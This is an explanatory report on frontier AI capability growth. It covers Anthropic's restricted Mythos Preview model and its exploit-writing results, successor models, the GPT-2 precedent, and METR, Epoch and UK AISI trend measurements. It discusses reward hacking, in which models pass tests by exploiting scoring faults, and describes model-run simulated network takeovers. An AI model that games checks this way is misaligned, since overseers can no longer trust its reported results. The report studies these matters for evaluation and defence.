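# Frontier AI capability growth and the successors of restricted models

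## What does it mean to assume that successors will follow?

AI developers sometimes withhold their most capable model, or give only vetted users access, because they judge that it could do serious harm if misused. Such a restriction covers only that model. The developer and its rivals keep training new ones, and someone may eventually offer the same abilities with fewer restrictions or none. People responsible for software, hospitals, banks or power grids then have to decide how much to prepare for a model they have never seen.

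That decision became a practical one on 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and did not put it on general sale. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, but it had also become very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations access to the model, reported that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

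An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a program that makes use of it, and the jump was largest at this step. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models had to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. That number needs some care because the test environment lacked the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, and because almost every successful run in the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview kept its lead when the testers removed those bugs. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked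 for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

These are the developer's own results, and outsiders could not inspect most of the flaws because more than 99% were still unpatched in April. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in three out of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended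 system. The model got stuck in a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment.

Eleven outside organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or a large cloud provider (for example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026), rather than running their own copy. The terms allowed only defensive security work. Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders testing a system send many of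 the same requests as attackers. It planned to block such requests in models for general sale.

Anthropic states that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must add protections. It also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even under a general release. The main reason for the restriction was hacking. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team wrote that its chief worry was that the model could turn single flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

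Anthropic never presented the restriction as permanent protection. On the day of the announcement, the company wrote that, given the pace of progress, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Carlini and colleagues say the programme aims to let defenders start on the most important systems before similar models become broadly available. The AI Security Institute, which had no product to promote, also thought it likely that developers would build more models with these abilities.

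### Who holds a model and who can use it

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. Frontier models from 2019 are far less capable than today's.

After training, a developer has a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others send requests to its service. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify.

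Whether a model is closed or its weights can be downloaded determines whether its safeguards can hold. Safeguards limit what users can do with a model, and they include training it to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking accounts. The operator of a closed model can tighten all of these after release, or cut off a customer. Someone running downloaded weights on their own machines has no operator above them and can retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer also cannot recall the weights once copies exist. Stability AI faced this problem in 2022, when the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion leaked. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the leak came 12 days after the company first offered the model, which was then available only through a hosted service.

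Closed models differ in who may use them. Under a restricted release, the developer limits access to users it has vetted, as with Mythos Preview. Under a general release, any customer can sign up, usually with safeguards, but the developer keeps the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 was on general release in April 2026 but was just as closed as Mythos Preview.

### Three kinds of successor

A successor here is a later model that equals or exceeds a given model. Three different events fit that description, and they require different preparations.

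The developer may release a stronger model itself. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of that class to ordinary users once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. It could try those safeguards first on a less risky model. Because the same developer has already considered the danger, it can restrict the stronger model too. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 to qualifying security professionals in a programme with three tiers of access. It had offered general customers Claude Fable 5, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*) called the best publicly available model when it came out.

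A rival may develop a model that is equally capable. Anthropic's terms do not bind the rival, which can choose other partners, use looser filters or make the model generally available. But if the model is closed, the rival still monitors its use and can close accounts, and a government knows which company to contact.

When an open-weight model matches the restricted one, nobody vets its users or sees what they ask, and users can train away its refusals. An "unrestricted successor" is a successor like this, which people can use without vetting or enforceable safeguards. The preparation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its unrestricted availability, and it is the interval that matters most to anyone defending a network. Researchers also use the term "lag" for the time between the first model to reach a capability level and the first model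 from another group to reach it. A rival's closed model can end a lag without ending the preparation window.

Calling a successor "equal" to a restricted model also requires naming the task, because models do not improve evenly. Carlini and colleagues point out that Opus 4.6 was already extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them unaided. A model might match Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities and fall far short at exploiting them.

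By their account, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Every developer of coding models pursues those gains for ordinary commercial reasons, so a rival could end up with a hacking tool without setting out to build one. This is a reason to expect successors of all three kinds, though it doesn't indicate when they will arrive.

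### The precedent of GPT-2

A developer had made a similar choice seven years earlier. The model is tiny by present standards, but the episode shows the whole sequence, from the model's restriction to the arrival of an open-weight model of equal capability.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the result. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

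From May, OpenAI called its approach a staged release, in which it published larger and larger versions of GPT-2 with time between them to study misuse. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Yet nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size, 1.5 billion parameters. Some of those who could have done so held back on purpose. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

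That restraint had to hold in every group, and it failed in one. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter model and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues value the cloud computing at about $50,000 and report scores similar to the original's on most of their tests. They adapted code from Grover, a comparable model from another laboratory, and could reuse much of it. Their post mentions OpenAI's August release, and OpenAI discussed their work in its November report, so an open-weight equivalent took between six and nine months to appear.

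OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) concludes that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once the smaller model and its description were public. It also cautions that the monitoring for misuse covered public forums, where the people discussing misuse showed little technical skill, and could not rule out efforts by states or sophisticated criminals.

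As with GPT-2, a developer that withholds a model in 2026 cannot stop other groups that know how to build one. The lag before others catch up is different, because students could copy GPT-2 for $50,000 and nobody reproduces a current frontier model on that budget. The danger is different too. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*) contrasts the vague precaution of 2019, over a model that turned out to be harmless, with the concrete prospect of giving attackers exploits for nearly all the world's software.

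### A forecast and a planning assumption

"Assume that successors will follow" can be a forecast or a planning assumption. A forecast might be that somebody will probably release an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview at writing exploits before the end of a given year. It can later be checked against what happened, and a careful forecaster attaches a probability to it. A planning assumption is a decision to act as if such a model will exist by then, because being unprepared for it would be worse than preparing unnecessarily. Whether the assumption is justified depends on the consequences of those two mistakes.

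A hospital that speeds up its security updates to prepare for AI-equipped attackers who never arrive has spent some money, but its computers are better protected. A hospital that waits for proof may find that it has two months to replace old systems when the work takes two years. If being unprepared would cost ten times as much as preparing, and preparation would prevent the loss, then preparing saves money on average even when the chance of a successor is only one in four. A person can therefore plan for a successor while thinking that one probably won't follow.

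Carlini and colleagues offer two examples from cryptography. In 2006 cryptographers began a competition for a new hash function (a procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint) called SHA-3, although nobody had broken the existing standard, SHA-2, and nobody has since. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST started work on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, knowing that such machines were probably more than a decade away. The SHA-3 case is more instructive because a forecast that SHA-2 would soon fail would have been wrong for twenty years, yet it was still sensible to pay for a tested replacement. The comparison makes the case for preparing for successor models look slightly stronger than it is, because designing a spare algorithm costs far less than changing how whole industries patch their software.

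Anthropic's advice mixes the two meanings. It sees no reason to think that hacking ability will level off at Mythos Preview, which is a forecast, and it tells defenders to prepare in the belief that the trend will probably continue, which is a plan based partly on that forecast. Anthropic also sells models that it urges defenders to use, which is a good reason to check the forecast against other people's measurements. The argument from unequal costs does not depend on the forecast.

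An assumption that is safe for one decision can be dangerous for another. The belief that others will soon have a similar model can justify a defender in preparing early, yet be too uncertain to justify a developer in publishing the model. Developers have used a similar argument for publishing. One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the next size of GPT-2 in May 2019 was that many actors could already train similar systems. Being wrong about that would have mattered little for a harmless model. With a model that writes working exploits, expecting a successor too soon is the worse mistake for a developer, though it was the safer one for the hospital. A defender who prepares too early can ease off, but a developer cannot take back published weights if the successor would not have come for years.

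The assumption that successors will follow also needs a date before anyone can act on it. A bank with three months will patch what it can and disconnect the rest, while with three years it can rebuild. Whether three months or three years is the better guess depends first on how fast the models are improving.

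## How fast are frontier models improving, and how is that measured?

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can track the progress of frontier models only for a while. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts its useful life at one to three years. After that, the leading models get nearly everything right, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers have therefore developed measures that should last longer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. UK AISI has applied METR's idea to hacking.

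All of them show rapid improvement, but their estimates of how long the measured ability takes to double range from three to eight months. That spread comes partly from real differences between skills and partly from the tests.

### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, though people often read it that way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and that a model that succeeds at them usually finishes several times faster.

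METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and added 66 shorter ones. Every task has a clear goal, and a program can score the result. METR then gives the model a harness (software that supplies tools and a procedure), runs it six times on each task and counts the successes.

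The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by e^β, so a larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

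Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds in 90% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 3 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 27 over the four doublings in task length from 15 minutes to four hours, or about 2.3 per doubling. They become even after 2.67 doublings, so the 50% horizon is 95 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve crosses after about one doubling, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With hundreds of tasks, no curve passes through every point, so a computer finds the h and β that fit best.

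A real model shows a wider gap between the two horizons. On the original set of tasks, METR estimated the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, quoting METR's report). The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

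GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task. This matters for judging attackers, who can often try again, because retrying would help them with tasks that a model sometimes completes but hardly at all with those it always fails.

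The table gives the main values. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The value for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report on METR's test of an early version. The January values differ somewhat from METR's later ones because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026.

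| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
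| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grows roughly exponentially, so METR expresses its growth as a doubling time. In its January figures, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

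The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older set of 170 tasks and 89 days on the new set. The models were largely the same, but on the new tasks the estimates for GPT-4 fell by a third or more and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better, but the change from 109 to 89 days is not evidence that AI progress accelerated.

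METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new horizon at about a working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time at 3.6 months. That doubling time is longer than 89 days but still much shorter than the seven months in the original paper.

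### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, since Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks. Few models have scores on all 41, because old models were never run on the newest benchmarks and testing a new model on an old benchmark reveals little if it will get nearly everything right.

Epoch borrows its solution from school examinations, where item response theory lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. A model that has taken two benchmarks links them. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, for example, scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. That result counts as evidence that FrontierMath is the harder test. The smaller GPT-5 nano, at its high setting, got 8% on FrontierMath, which counts as evidence that it is the weaker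 model. With enough overlaps of this kind, a computer can estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, whose core is another logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When α is high, scores rise steeply within a few ECI points, and Epoch AI expects the benchmark to saturate quickly.

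The formula uses C and D only through their difference, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, because doubling every C and D and halving every α would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* therefore chooses two fixed points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at its medium setting at 150. On this scale, GPT-5 mini scores 142 and GPT-5 nano scores 139.

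Epoch estimates that frontier models have improved by 14 points a year on its index since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An earlier Epoch estimate, from data up to December 2025, was about 15 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 14 points a year, an improvement equal to that from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take about 17 months.

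The steady rise in ECI points and the repeated doubling of METR's horizon reflect much the same growth. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This agreement is some evidence that METR's trend is not peculiar to its own tasks, but the evidence is limited because both measures rely on tests that a computer can mark.

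A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against ranking people and AI models on one scale, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, and tries scoring four separate abilities instead. A successor with the same ECI as a restricted model may not match it at writing exploits. ECI is a reasonable guide to when another developer will have a model of similar general capability, but defenders need to know about hacking ability in particular.

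### UK AISI's cyber time horizon

The British institute measures that more directly. Its narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness, for instance by working out what a program does without its source code or by breaking into a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* converts the results into a time horizon. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the institute uses experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. The main figure it reports is the 80% horizon.

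Each model may use at most 2.5 million tokens per task, including everything it reads and writes while working. The institute chose this low limit to make results from different years comparable, and accepts that it understates what the best models can do. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the faster pace. The institute then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both substantially outperformed both trends. It says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

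Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, independently measured the same kind of skill with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With a limit of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks, compared with 12 hours on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. So a model's horizon in one field is a poor guide to its horizon in another. The growth rates are closer. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon since late 2024.

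These exercises test skills separately, but a real intrusion requires an attacker to chain many of them together. To test that, the institute uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these, The Last Ones, is the 32-step takeover of a company network that Mythos Preview first completed in April. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the exercise does not test whether it could have broken in. The institute records how many steps a model completes for a given number of tokens, so it can measure progress even in models that never finish. It allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the narrow tasks, and found that performance would probably keep improving with more.

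Two ranges are too few to calculate a doubling time, but they did show improvement between versions of the same model. In the institute's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed the industrial-control range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck. A defender who tracks progress only by new model releases may therefore miss a real increase in ability.

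### Where the tests run out

The most serious problem with both time horizons is a shortage of hard tasks. Fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model completes nearly every task, its success rate would drop to 50% only on tasks longer than any in the set, and a handful of runs can move the estimate by many hours.

METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others take. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. This is why the interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, told people who took the number at face value, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR tested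 Mythos Preview, it reported a time horizon of 16 hours, but only five tasks were that long or longer. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the larger January set nearly saturated.

The British institute has the same problem with fewer tasks. Only six in its suite take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a horizon, so it can't say how far the model exceeded the trend. The jump is consistent with faster progress, but a model too capable for the test to measure would produce roughly the same result.

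Cheating adds another kind of uncertainty. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the records of each run for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. How they score these runs can change the measured horizon a great deal. Suppose the invented model from earlier passes a quarter of its runs on four-hour tasks without cheating and another quarter by cheating. Its 50% horizon would be 95 minutes if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about two hours if it discarded them, and four hours if it counted them as successes.

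The spread is much wider for a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's June 2026 estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. For most purposes it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats has not done the task. This is less clearly right for hacking, since finding an unguarded way around a computer's rules is part of what an attacker does. A run that fails as a programming exercise may still be evidence of the ability that worries defenders.

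### From test tasks to real ones

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks behind METR's chart are contrived and that the people who set the human times were a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks seldom penalize mistakes or involve other people, and a program must be able to score the outcome. METR also accepts that its human times are probably too long, because someone new to a problem needs longer than a professional who already knows the code. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about when AI might replace workers. That goes too far, because the chart tracks progress on a broad set of programming problems, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of anybody's job.

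Records from inside AI companies show how large the gap between benchmark results and real work can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, who finds the benchmark trends badly misleading, estimates that the horizon for 80% success on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible assignments, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

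Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's figures support him much more at an 80% success rate than at 50%. If we fit METR's kind of curve to the two March percentages and then to the two October ones, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, a doubling time of around five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes. The calculation is rough, since each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that the agents became able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes that OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the success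 rates understate the progress.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The article's explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, works best where a computer can check the answer.

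That weakness is only limited comfort for defenders. An exploit either runs or fails, and a model can test its own attempts, so the gap between benchmark and practice is likely to be smaller for exploit writing than for research management. The gap is probably wider in biology and chemistry, where checking an answer requires a slow physical experiment, so the doubling times for software and hacking do not transfer to those fields.

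The cyber tests also still do not include active defences. The institute is building new ranges that do, but until it has results from them, its figures show only how quickly models are getting better at attacking systems that do not respond to the attack.

The public charts may also lag behind the models that developers use internally. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on easily measured tasks. The evidence included three internal models better than any the public had seen. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the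 pace had otherwise stayed the same.

METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning on this point, so outsiders cannot check which account is more accurate.

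## How far ahead can the trend be projected?

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, its future value depends on where it stands now and how long a doubling takes:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is today's horizon, t is the time ahead and d is the doubling time. The table starts from the 16-hour horizon that METR reported for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Three of the doubling times are METR's estimates from January 2026. The fourth, four months, is close to several later estimates.

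| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 66 hours | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |
| 4 months | 45 hours | 128 hours | 1,020 hours |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 42 hours | 110 hours | 760 hours |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 31 hours | 58 hours | 210 hours |

The fastest and slowest projections differ by a factor of about two after six months, nearly five after a year, and 22 after two years. At 40 hours a week, the two-year projections in the last column range from five weeks of work to more than two years of work.

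To find the date when the trend reaches a given horizon, we can rearrange the formula as t = d × log₂(H/H₀). A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If we count from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the horizon reaches a month in February 2027 at the fastest rate and in January 2028 at the slowest.

The starting point and the doubling time are both uncertain. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and METR's interval for it runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, the projected dates for reaching any given level differ by almost 11 months. That gap stays the same however far ahead we project, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows. For the trend since 2023, METR (2026) gives a doubling-time interval of 107 to 161 days. Starting from 16 hours, that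 produces one-year projections of 77 to 170 hours. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on a shorter period.

### What has to keep growing

An exponential curve fits the past trend well. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, because it had seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The good fit so far is therefore weak evidence about when growth will stop.

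Extending the curve assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue. Developers have used more computing power for training ("compute"), found methods that get more out of it, and raised the money to pay for both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast each has grown. Training compute for leading models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, or to a tenth by one estimate. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and AI developers' revenue about threefold. But there is little public data on training compute since 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether it is still growing that fast in late 2026.

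These inputs roughly account for the progress that Epoch AI measures. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling either compute or efficiency adds about seven points to a model's ECI score. At the growth rates above, compute should add about ten points a year and efficiency about seven. The total of 17 is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures and the 16.4 that OpenAI measures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers usually calculate efficiency as the progress that compute does not explain. Still, the estimates suggest that if compute stopped growing, progress would fall to about seven points a year, even if efficiency kept improving at its current rate.

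Slower growth in compute might also slow the development of new methods, because researchers need compute to test them. OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other work. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the time horizon's growth as proportional to compute growth and apply the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030. In this scenario, models can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. The 2029 date is roughly what a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 would give, and although models have since improved faster than that, a compute slowdown could still delay progress.

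Cunningham and colleagues name electric power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits on compute. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects. Capital is less predictable than power supply, since investors fund most of the developers' spending and can change their minds quickly.

The cost of running the models could also slow their use even as their horizons lengthen, because a model that can do a task may still be too expensive to use for it. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview on finding vulnerabilities and concluded that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder's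 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026).

The fast growth since 2024 may also be partly a one-off. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. A developer can scale up reinforcement learning quickly while it uses a small share of training compute. If that share is 1%, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, but if it is half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. If this explanation is right, the doubling time should lengthen again as reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute.

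### Can AI research speed itself up?

The case for still faster growth is that better models help to build the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Automating research would not guarantee that, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than the models improve at finding them. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

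return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both triple each year, so the return equals 1. The 6.5 converts efficiency gains into capability, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. The condition is met if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

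The actual productivity gain is estimated at about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about fourfold. At that rate, one extra ECI point leads to a little over half a point in the next generation and about a third of a point in the one after, and the effect dies away. These later gains still bring the total to more than two points. AI can therefore speed up AI research considerably without starting a runaway process.

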